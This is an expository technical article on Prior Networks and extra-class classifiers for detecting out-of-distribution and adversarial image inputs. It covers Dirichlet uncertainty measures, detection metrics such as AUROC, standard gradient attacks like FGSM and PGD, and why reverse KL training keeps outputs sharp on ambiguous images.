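# Prior Networks and extra-class training for detecting out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

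## Why does an ordinary classifier need help with unfamiliar and adversarial inputs?

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. It does this even when the picture shows something that is not on the list, or when someone has altered it to produce a wrong label. Prior Networks and classifiers with an extra class both address this problem by changing how the network is trained, so that its output indicates when the label is unreliable. A Prior Network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet distribution. A classifier with an extra class has at least one output beyond the known classes, reserved for inputs that the system should reject.

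### Logits and softmax

For K known classes, the last layer of an ordinary classifier computes K numbers, the logits z₁ to z_K. A logit can be any real number, and a larger one counts in favour of its class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the logits are 5, 2 and 1. The softmax gives 94% for cat, 5% for dog and 2% for ship (rounded). Logits of −5, −8 and −9 give the same percentages, because only the differences between logits matter. A picture with strong evidence for "cat" and a picture with weak evidence for everything can therefore produce identical probabilities.

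The K probabilities must also sum to one, so the network must divide all its probability among the known classes. It can come closest to "none of these" by giving every class the same probability, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to do this for unfamiliar pictures. Equal probabilities are rare in practice because the exponential magnifies small differences between logits. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted digit received an average probability of 91%.

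### Benign, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs

A benign, or in-distribution, input is an unaltered input from the distribution on which the classifier was trained. For example, a new photograph of a ship is benign for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes that include ships, trucks and cats. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from another source and usually shows none of the known classes. A photograph of a house number from the SVHN collection is OOD for that network.

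An adversarial input is one that somebody has changed slightly to make the network misclassify it. The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their network labelled a photograph "panda" with a probability of 57.7%. They then shifted every pixel value by about the smallest amount an ordinary image file can record, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3%. The picture looked the same to a human viewer. Unlike the house number, the altered panda still had a correct label, so the best outcome is to classify it correctly and the second best is to reject it.

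A network's architecture is one cause of high confidence (the probability of the predicted class) on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, αx eventually stays inside a single region. The gaps between the logits then grow linearly with α, and the probability of the leading class approaches 1. This happens for almost every x, provided that no two classes' logits have the same linear part within a region.

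Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. To test whether the effect still occurs, Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images and forced them back into the valid pixel range. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave more than 95% confidence to 99.9% of them. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs would have accepted those images.

### Data uncertainty and distributional uncertainty

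Even when low confidence is appropriate, it can have more than one cause. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) separates data uncertainty from distributional uncertainty. Data uncertainty comes from overlap or noise between the known classes. For example, a sloppy digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should get roughly 50% for each, and collecting more digits will not change that. Distributional uncertainty comes from an input being unlike the training data, as a Greek letter is for a digit classifier. The network may well output 50% and 50% for the letter too, so the two cases can't be told apart from those numbers alone. The difference matters because an unfamiliar kind of input is a reason to gather new training data, while a sloppy digit is not.

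Malinin and Gales also describe model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right weights for the network given limited training data. Bayesian methods, which consider many plausible settings of the weights instead of one, treat uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs as part of model uncertainty. Ideally, these settings give similar outputs near the training data and different outputs elsewhere.

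### The baseline scores

Later experiments compare new methods with a handful of older scores. The simplest is the maximum softmax probability, meaning the confidence itself. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it because OOD inputs, although their confidence is often high, still tend to get less of it than benign inputs do. Five years later it was still hard to beat as a general-purpose baseline, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Entropy uses all K probabilities:

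$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln p_c$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all classes have equal shares.

Monte-Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's units at each step. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) kept dropout on after training, ran each input through the network many times and averaged the outputs. They showed that this approximates a Bayesian calculation. In a deep ensemble, the outputs vary because they come from several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) introduced deep ensembles as a way to estimate uncertainty.

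Both methods give a spread of predictions as well as an average. If two passes through a two-class network both give (0.5, 0.5), the input looks ambiguous on each pass. If one pass gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), but the uncertainty comes from disagreement between the passes. Mutual information measures this disagreement as the entropy of the average minus the average entropy of the passes. It is 0 in the first case and ln 2, about 0.69, in the second.

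### From a score to a detector

Any of these scores becomes a detector once somebody picks a threshold and rejects the inputs on the wrong side of it. Here are ten invented inputs, two of them OOD, in order from least to most confident:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
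| Input | benign | OOD | benign | OOD | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign | benign |

A threshold of 0.65 rejects the first four inputs. These include both OOD inputs, for a true positive rate of 100%, and two of the eight benign inputs, for a false positive rate of 25%. A threshold of 0.50 halves both rates.

The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input looks more suspicious than a random benign one. The table contains 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of one OOD input and one benign input. The OOD input at rank 2 is ahead of seven benign inputs and the one at rank 4 is ahead of six, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 81%. Random scores give 50% and perfect scores give 100%. A value well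 below 50% means that the score tends to rank benign inputs as more suspicious than OOD ones.

The AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is another name for the true positive rate, and precision is the share of rejected inputs that are OOD. (This is unrelated to the precision of a Dirichlet distribution.) A common way to compute the AUPR is to average the precision at each rank where an OOD input appears. In the table, the precision is 1/2 at rank 2 and 2/4 at rank 4, so the AUPR is 50. Chance level is the percentage of positives in the test, here 20, so an AUPR means little unless that percentage is known. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's tests, 33% of the inputs were CIFAR-10 images and the other 67% were photographs of scenes. The maximum softmax probability had an AUPR of 97 with the scenes as positives and 89 with the CIFAR-10 images as positives, while the AUROC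 was 95 either way.

With CIFAR-10 as the benign data and SVHN as the OOD data, Malinin and Gales measured an AUROC of 90.1 for an ordinary network's maximum probability and 90.8 for its entropy. Monte-Carlo dropout did no better, scoring 90.6 with the entropy of the averaged output and 83.7 with mutual information. Hein and colleagues got only 85.0 for the maximum probability on the same datasets with a different network, so the baseline can vary by several points. Even with an AUROC of 85.0, their network accepted 78% of the SVHN images at the threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images.

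Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when the classes overlap, as the distinction between data and distributional uncertainty would suggest. Malinin and Gales used the entropy of an ordinary network's predictions to separate handwritten digits from Omniglot's handwritten characters, and reached an AUROC of 98.8. The AUROC fell to 58.4 when they added heavy noise to the network's inputs in both training and testing. With mutual information from Monte-Carlo dropout, it fell less, from 99.3 to 79.1.

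### Attacks and what the attacker knows

In a small-perturbation attack, the attacker starts from a benign input and searches for a change within a fixed size limit that makes the network err. An L-infinity limit of ε lets each pixel value change by at most ε. An L2 limit caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why tiny changes are enough. If a linear function has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the result by εmn. With thousands of pixels, this shift can be large even when ε is small, and they argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness.

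Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step. It computes how the network's loss L (its training error on the correct label y) changes with each pixel value, and moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the iterative version, which takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the limit after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from many random points near the same image and kept reaching similar loss values. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

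A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Even so, a black-box attack built on a substitute network often works on the original classifier. Either kind of attacker may or may not know about the detector. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attackers who know the classifier but are unaware of the detector from attackers who fully know both, with partial knowledge in between. A paper can therefore report a white-box attack in which the attacker never tried to evade the detector.

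An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector to try to get a wrong label and a normal-looking score at the same time. Some later experiments measure how often both succeed, which they call the joint success rate. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), asks for strong adaptive attacks in any evaluation, because the field has a history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones.

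The maximum softmax probability can fail to detect adversarial images even when the attack is not adaptive. Hein and colleagues ran 80 steps of PGD against their ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence was 0.949 on benign images and 1.000 on attacked ones, and the AUROC was 3.4%. Rejecting the most confident inputs instead would catch these particular images, but an attacker could evade that rule by stopping once the confidence reached a normal level.

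In adversarial training, the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it the correct label for each attacked image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem, in which the developer looks for the weights that minimise the loss under the worst change the limit allows. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. NIST lists adversarial training among the few defences that have proved resilient, though it takes more computation and usually loses some accuracy on benign inputs. The network can also be confident in its remaining errors. The adversarially trained digit classifier of Goodfellow and colleagues still misread 17.9% of FGSM images, down from 89.4%, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 81.4%.

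### Changing the output or adding one

A modest remedy keeps the K softmax outputs and trains the network towards equal class probabilities on outlier data, meaning examples on which it should not be confident. Hein and colleagues tried this with noise images on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Average confidence fell from 0.800 to 0.327 on SVHN but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those of CIFAR-10. The outputs also still don't distinguish data uncertainty from distributional uncertainty, because equal probabilities remain correct for a benign image that could belong to any of the classes.

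A Prior Network uses the K numbers from its last layer to define a distribution over class probabilities. The overall level of these numbers, which an ordinary classifier's softmax discards, determines how sharp that distribution is. An ambiguous digit and a Greek letter can therefore have the same average class probabilities but different distributions.

The other idea is to add an output so that the network can assign probability to something besides the known classes. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) gives a design for an extra class and proves that it prevents arbitrarily high confidence far from the training data. In ReLU networks of this design, the extra class comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from that data. But the guarantee concerns distant inputs, and the altered panda was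 very close to the original photograph.

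## How does a Prior Network express that it does not know?

Ensembles and dropout produce a spread of predictions by running several networks, or several versions of one network, on the same input. Malinin and Gales proposed training a single network, the Prior Network, to output such a spread directly, as a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. One pass then gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty.

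### The simplex and the Dirichlet distribution

A list of K probabilities that sum to one is a point on a simplex, which is a triangle when there are three classes. Each corner of the triangle represents certainty in one class, the centre represents one third for each class, and the middle of an edge represents an even split between two classes. For an input, an ensemble of 50 networks produces 50 points on this triangle. A Prior Network produces a density over the whole triangle, which is high wherever a list of probabilities is plausible for that input.

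Malinin and Gales chose the Dirichlet distribution for this density because it is mathematically convenient: its mean and its uncertainty measures have exact formulas. For a point μ = (μ₁, …, μ_K) on the simplex, the density is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\Gamma(\alpha_1)\cdots\Gamma(\alpha_K)}\; \mu_1^{\alpha_1-1}\cdots\mu_K^{\alpha_K-1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_K$$

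The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-integers, and the fraction in front makes the total probability equal one. The positive numbers α₁ to α_K are the concentrations, one per class, and their sum α₀ is the precision. If every concentration is one, the exponents are zero and the density is flat. If every concentration is above one, the density vanishes at the edges and has a single peak inside, which gets narrower as the precision grows. Concentrations below one make the density rise towards the edges and corners.

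*Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of such methods by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), explains that concentrations also behave like counts of evidence. Suppose a statistician starts with a flat Dirichlet over three classes, (1, 1, 1), and then observes labels. Bayes' rule adds one to a class's concentration for each label of that class, so 33 labels of each class lead to (34, 34, 34). A Prior Network has no labels to count for a new picture, so training has to teach it to output concentrations as if it had counted them.

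To keep the concentrations positive, Malinin and Gales took the exponential of each logit: α_c = e^{z_c}. The mean of the Dirichlet is then

$$p_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

which is the softmax. A Prior Network therefore predicts classes exactly as an ordinary classifier would from the same logits. The difference lies in the overall level of the logits. The logits (5, 2, 1) and (−5, −8, −9) from the cat, dog and ship example have the same softmax, but the first set gives a precision of about 159 and the second a precision of about 0.007.

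### Why ordinary training leaves the precision undetermined

Since any softmax classifier has logits, one could try to read a precision off a network that already exists. This doesn't work, because ordinary training pays no attention to the precision. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label y:

$$-\ln p_y = -\ln \frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0}$$

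Adding a constant b to every logit multiplies every concentration by e^b. This factor cancels when the concentrations are normalized into probabilities, so the loss stays the same. For example, if the first class is correct, concentrations of (8, 1, 1) and (800, 100, 100) both give it a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.223, although the second distribution is far sharper. The loss therefore does not constrain the precision, and the value the network learns is a by-product of training.

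More labels of the same kind would not help, because the probability of a single label under the Dirichlet is the mean, α_y/α₀, whatever the precision. *Information Aware Max-Norm Dirichlet Networks for Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) also states that cross-entropy training, as a form of maximum likelihood estimation, cannot infer the spread of the predictive distribution. A Prior Network therefore needs a loss that rewards high precision on benign inputs and low precision on outlier training data.

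### The three intended outputs

For a clear benign input, the network should output a sharp Dirichlet at the corner of the correct class. For a benign input that could belong to any of the classes, the Dirichlet should be just as sharp but at the centre. This represents high confidence that the classes are equally probable, which is the right response to data uncertainty. If only two classes overlap, as with the sloppy digit between a 1 and a 7, the peak should be between those two corners. For an OOD input such as the Greek letter, the Dirichlet should be flat, so that every list of class probabilities is equally plausible.

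Ulmer and colleagues illustrated the difference with petal measurements from three species of iris. They compared an evidential network, a relative of the Prior Network that needs no outlier data, with an ensemble of 50 networks and 50 dropout passes. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the evidential network put its density between the corners for those two species. For a point far from all the flowers, its density was almost uniform, while the ensemble and dropout still favoured two of the species. These were single test points in a small dataset, and Ulmer and colleagues warn that the intended shapes are idealised, because the usual way of training does not reward a network for producing them.

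### Data, distributional and model uncertainty in one formula

The Bayesian average over plausible weights θ, given the training data D, has one term for data uncertainty and one for model uncertainty. Malinin and Gales inserted a third term between them:

$$P(y=c \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{p(y=c \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\; \underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\; \underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\; d\mu\, d\theta$$

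The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The training data leave some doubt about the right weights. Given the weights, the input x leaves some doubt about the class probabilities μ, and the Dirichlet describes this doubt. Given μ, the label may still be uncertain. Averaging over μ first gives the ordinary Bayesian formula but discards the shape of the Dirichlet, which distinguishes an ambiguous input from an unfamiliar one.

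In practice, nobody can compute the integral over the weights of a large network exactly. Malinin and Gales replaced the model term with a point estimate, which puts all the probability on the one set of weights θ̂ that training produced:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \delta(\theta - \hat\theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(\mu \mid x, D) \approx p(\mu \mid x, \hat\theta)$$

Malinin and Gales assumed that a single set of weights is good enough with suitable regularisation and enough training data. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that this step eliminates the hierarchy the paper had just introduced and leaves very little that is Bayesian. The objection is fair for the networks in the paper. The spread of predictions in a Bayesian method follows from having limited data, whereas a Prior Network with fixed weights learns the spread as an output, like the class label, so the spread can be wrong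 on inputs that resemble neither the benign nor the outlier training data. An ensemble of Prior Networks would restore the model-uncertainty term, but would need more than one pass.

### Four measures of uncertainty

A detector needs one score per input, and Malinin and Gales compared four. Two of them, the maximum probability and the entropy H of the mean, are the baseline scores of an ordinary classifier. They measure total uncertainty and depend only on the mean p, so they cannot distinguish a Dirichlet with a sharp peak at the centre of the simplex from a flat one.

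Mutual information works as it does for an ensemble, except that the average runs over the Dirichlet instead of over separate predictions:

$$I = H(p) - \mathbb{E}[H(\mu)], \qquad \mathbb{E}[H(\mu)] = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_c+1)\big)$$

Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The expected entropy, E[H(μ)], measures data uncertainty, and the remainder, I, measures distributional uncertainty.

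Differential entropy measures how spread out the density itself is:

$$h = -\int \mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha)\, \ln \mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha)\, d\mu$$

The differential entropy of the Dirichlet is highest when the Dirichlet is flat. Unlike ordinary entropy, it can be negative, and only comparisons between its values matter here. Malinin and Gales considered it well suited to measuring distributional uncertainty, though they noted that it also reflects some data uncertainty.

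### A worked example with three classes

The concentrations (34, 34, 34) and (1, 1, 1) both give each class a mean probability of one third, so both have a maximum probability of 0.333 and an entropy of ln 3 = 1.099. An ordinary classifier would give the same output for the two corresponding inputs.

The expected entropy is different. When all three concentrations equal a, the formula reduces to ψ(3a + 1) − ψ(a + 1), and for whole numbers this is a sum of fractions:

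$$(34,34,34):\quad \tfrac{1}{35} + \tfrac{1}{36} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{102} \approx 1.089, \qquad I \approx 1.099 - 1.089 = 0.010$$

$$(1,1,1):\quad \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.833, \qquad I \approx 1.099 - 0.833 = 0.265$$

(The last figure uses unrounded values.) Mutual information is thus about 27 times as high for the flat Dirichlet, because its class probabilities vary more. The standard deviation of each class probability is about 0.05 for (34, 34, 34), so nearly every plausible list of probabilities is close to even. For (1, 1, 1) it is about 0.24, and many plausible lists strongly favour one class.

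The table also includes a confident prediction, (100, 1, 1), and concentrations of (0.2, 0.2, 0.2), which are not among the three intended outputs. These produce spikes at all three corners, as if the input certainly belonged to one class but it was unclear which.

| Concentrations | Shape | Maximum probability | Entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
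| (100, 1, 1) | sharp at a corner | 0.980 | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.008 | −7.25 |
| (34, 34, 34) | sharp at the centre | 0.333 | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.010 | −3.45 |
| (1, 1, 1) | flat | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | spikes at all corners | 0.333 | 1.099 | 0.415 | 0.684 | −4.82 |

The flat Dirichlet is more uncertain than the two sharp ones by both mutual information and differential entropy. But mutual information is much higher for the spikes than for the flat Dirichlet, while differential entropy is lower.

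### When the choice of measure matters

If the classes are distinct, nearly every benign input should produce a sharp Dirichlet at a corner, and the detector only has to separate that shape from a flat one. Any of the four measures can do this, as the table shows. Malinin and Gales gave this explanation for their results on ordinary images. With clean handwritten digits from MNIST as benign data and Omniglot characters as OOD data, all four measures had an AUROC between 99.5 and 100. On CIFAR-10, their AUROCs were also within half a point of each other for each OOD dataset.

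The measures differed more in detecting the network's own mistakes on MNIST, where maximum probability scored 99.0 and differential entropy scored 92.9. The network is likely to misclassify an ambiguous digit even though it is a familiar kind of input, so total uncertainty predicts errors better.

To see what happens when classes overlap, Malinin and Gales generated artificial data from three round Gaussian clusters with equally spaced centres, one cluster per class. They trained a small Prior Network with one hidden layer of 50 units. With narrow clusters (σ = 1), entropy and differential entropy were both low among the training data and high elsewhere. With wide, overlapping clusters (σ = 4), entropy was high both in the overlap and far from the data, so it could not separate ambiguous points from unfamiliar ones. Differential entropy remained low across the whole region of training data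 and high outside it. The experiment demonstrates the principle under easy conditions, because Malinin and Gales knew exactly where the region of training data ended.

A harder test compared MNIST with Omniglot under heavy noise, where the ordinary network's entropy had performed very badly. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3.0, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, made many digits ambiguous. The MNIST network's outlier training data were synthetic images from a statistical model of the digits, so its training included no Omniglot images.

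| Network and measure | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, entropy | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| Monte-Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3 | 79.1 |
| Prior Network, entropy | 100.0 | 51.8 |
| Prior Network, mutual information | 99.5 | 22.3 |
| Prior Network, differential entropy | 100.0 | 99.8 |

Detection using differential entropy barely got worse, while detection using the entropy of the same Prior Network fell almost to chance. This supports the claim that the shape of the Dirichlet can carry information that the mean lacks. However, the result comes from only one pair of simple datasets, and the scores have no error bars, which the conference reviewer had criticised in the submitted version.

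The 22.3 for mutual information is harder to reconcile with the theory. If the noisy digits had produced sharp peaks at the centre and the Omniglot characters flat densities, mutual information would have separated them too, but the digits tended to get the higher values. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, found the same reversal when they revisited the overlapping clusters. With the 2018 loss, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than outside the training data. They traced this to the loss, which lowers the precision on ambiguous inputs instead of producing a sharp peak at the centre.

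The spiked Dirichlet in the worked example may explain why one measure failed while the other succeeded. If the noisy digits received concentrations below one, they would have higher mutual information than a flat Dirichlet but lower differential entropy. The 99.8 would then reflect successful detection, but it would not be evidence that the network had learned the intended response to ambiguity. The kind of uncertainty that differential entropy measures also depends on the loss. In the 2019 experiments, it behaved like a measure of distributional uncertainty under the old loss and more like a measure of total uncertainty under the new one.

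### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Some researchers doubt that mutual information is the right measure of ignorance, even for a network that outputs the intended shapes. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that such a measure should be highest when the distribution over class probabilities is flat. Mutual information fails this requirement. With two classes and logarithms to base 2, it is 0.28 for a flat distribution and reaches its maximum of 1 only when the distribution puts half its weight on certainty in each class. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than lack of knowledge.

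Wimmer and colleagues also question the subtraction behind it. A flat Dirichlet over three classes has an expected entropy of 0.833, which counts as data uncertainty. But a network that has no information about an input has no basis for estimating how ambiguous that input is. In their experiments, estimated data uncertainty was often high with little training data and fell as they added more, although the true ambiguity of the images had not changed.

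Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026) reply in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* that such measures need no axioms because they follow from the choice of loss. Their derivation gives exactly the expected entropy and mutual information for the logarithmic loss, and other measures for other losses. It also gives a third term, the gap between the model's average prediction and the true class probabilities, which the model cannot compute from its own output. The model can therefore give a wrong answer even when expected entropy and mutual information are both low.

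In practice, mutual information detects OOD inputs better than the criticism might suggest. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared it with two alternatives derived from other losses, using CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, three OOD datasets and three ways of obtaining a spread of predictions. Mutual information had the highest AUROC in all nine combinations, though often by a point or less. For example, with an ensemble and SVHN, it scored 87.2 against 86.8 and 77.6. *probly* (2026), a paper on uncertainty-aware machine learning, also describes the split into expected entropy and mutual information as still standard practice. But Hofman and colleagues tested ensembles, dropout and a Laplace approximation, in which the spread comes from varying the weights. In a Prior Network the loss determines the spread, and the noisy digits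 show that mutual information can then change in the wrong direction.

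## How is a Prior Network trained, and why does the loss matter?

A Prior Network could learn when to output a sharp Dirichlet and when to output a flat one if each training image came with a target Dirichlet. Nobody knows the right targets, because the dataset has only one label per image, which doesn't show whether the image was clear or ambiguous. Malinin and Gales therefore set the targets by hand. Their first loss, from 2018, handled ambiguous images badly. Their 2019 replacement mainly swaps the two arguments of the KL divergence in that loss.

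### Target concentrations and the two-part loss

In the 2019 version, an image with label c has the target concentrations

$$\beta^{(c)}_k = \begin{cases} \beta + 1 & \text{if } k = c \\ 1 & \text{if } k \neq c \end{cases}$$

where β is a number that the developer chooses. Malinin and Gales used 100 for benign images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for the simpler MNIST and SVHN. With three classes and β = 100, the target for a cat is (101, 1, 1), which corresponds to counting 100 "cat" labels from a flat start. For outlier training data β is 0, so the target is the flat (1, 1, 1).

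The loss adds up the mismatch D between target and output on the two kinds of data:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[D_{\beta=100}\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\big[D_{\beta=0}\big]$$

The outlier weight γ sets how much the second part of the loss counts. Ulmer and colleagues found that most Prior Network losses have two such parts, one for classifying correctly and one for producing a flat output, though some methods get the flat output without outlier data. Malinin and Gales took their outliers from other image collections, such as CIFAR-100 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Adversarial images can also be used in place of these outliers, with different targets.

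For D they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution q is from another distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,q] = \int p(\mu)\, \ln\frac{p(\mu)}{q(\mu)}\, d\mu$$

KL-divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. The forward KL-divergence, KL[target ‖ output], becomes very large if the output has almost no density where the target has a lot. The reverse KL-divergence, KL[output ‖ target], becomes very large if the output has density where the target has almost none. The order doesn't affect the solution when a network can match its target exactly, but it matters for ambiguous images because their labels conflict.

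### Why forward KL flattens the output on ambiguous images

An image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog probably appears only once in the training set. But the set also contains similar images, some labelled "cat" and some "dog", and the network gives similar images similar outputs. So in effect, training minimises the average loss over the possible labels, weighted by their probabilities P₁ to P_K.

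For an ordinary classifier, this averaging is harmless, because cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal P₁ to P_K. The forward KL-divergence averages differently, as Malinin and Gales showed:

$$\sum_c P_c\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\big] = \mathrm{KL}\Big[\sum_c P_c\, \mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\Big] + \text{const}$$

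The constant does not depend on the output α. The effective target on the right is a mixture of Dirichlets. For the cat-or-dog image, it has one peak at the cat corner, one at the dog corner and almost nothing in between. No single Dirichlet has that shape, and forward KL heavily penalises missing either peak, so the best-fitting Dirichlet covers both peaks and also spreads over the rest of the simplex.

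The best fit follows from setting the derivative with respect to each concentration to zero. The output must then match the mixture's expected log-probabilities:

$$\psi(\alpha_c) - \psi(\alpha_0) = \sum_k P_k\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(k)})}[\ln \mu_c]$$

With classes cat, dog and ship and β = 100, the expected log-probability of "cat" is −0.02 under the cat target (101, 1, 1) and −5.21 under the dog target (1, 101, 1). The average over the two targets is −2.61 for "cat" and, by symmetry, for "dog". "Ship" has −5.21 under both. A sharp Dirichlet halfway between cat and dog would have about −0.7 for each of the two animals. To reach −2.61 for both, the density must put much of its weight where the probability of one of them is close to zero.

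Solving the three equations numerically gives concentrations of about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) and a precision of 0.73, which is lower than the outlier target's precision of 3. The mean is also wrong because it assigns 23% probability to "ship", although no similar training image has that label.

This also happens when the labels are unevenly split. If 90% of the labels are "cat" and 10% are "dog", the same equations give a precision of 1.4 and a mean of 70% cat, 16% dog and 14% ship. The effect is worse with more classes. With ten classes and an even split between two of them, those two get 18% each, and the eight impossible classes share the remaining 64%.

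### Why reverse KL keeps it sharp

Reversing the arguments changes what the loss averages. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in the concentrations, apart from the normalising term, which doesn't involve the output. A weighted average of reverse KL-divergences therefore reduces to a divergence from one ordinary Dirichlet:

$$\sum_c P_c\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\big] = \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\bar\beta)\big] + \text{const}, \qquad \bar\beta = \sum_c P_c\, \beta^{(c)}$$

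For the cat-or-dog image, the average of (101, 1, 1) and (1, 101, 1) is (51, 51, 1). The resulting distribution has a single sharp peak between the two corners, as intended, and a precision of 103. Every benign target has this precision, β + K, however ambiguous the image is.

| | Concentrations | Precision | Mean (cat, dog, ship) | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
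| Ambiguous image, forward KL | (0.28, 0.28, 0.17) | 0.73 | 39%, 39%, 23% | 0.62 | −4.28 |
| Ambiguous image, reverse KL | (51, 51, 1) | 103 | 50%, 50%, 1% | 0.009 | −5.24 |
| Outlier target | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Training with forward KL makes the ambiguous benign image look more anomalous than an outlier when measured by precision or mutual information, but differential entropy still ranks the two correctly. This fits the earlier result with noisy MNIST digits, where differential entropy worked and mutual information did not, although that network had ten classes and slightly different targets.

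Malinin and Gales tested both losses on their three overlapping clusters, with outlier training points in a thin shell around the data. Expected entropy should measure data uncertainty, but under forward KL it was uniform over the whole region of training data. Under reverse KL, it was highest where the classes overlapped, and mutual information was low throughout the training data and high outside it.

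Written out, the reverse loss for an image with label probabilities P₁ to P_K is

$$\beta \sum_c P_c\, \big(\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_c)\big) - h(\alpha) + \text{const}$$

where h is the differential entropy. For large concentrations ψ is close to the natural logarithm, so the first term is close to β times the ordinary cross-entropy. Reverse KL thus already includes a strong incentive to classify correctly. On outliers β is 0, the first term disappears, and training simply maximises the differential entropy.

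The same averaging applies where benign and outlier data overlap. If an image is equally likely to appear as a benign cat or as an outlier, and γ is 1, its target is (51, 1, 1), halfway between (101, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). With γ = 10, the target is about (10, 1, 1). A larger outlier weight therefore lowers the precision on benign images that resemble the outliers.

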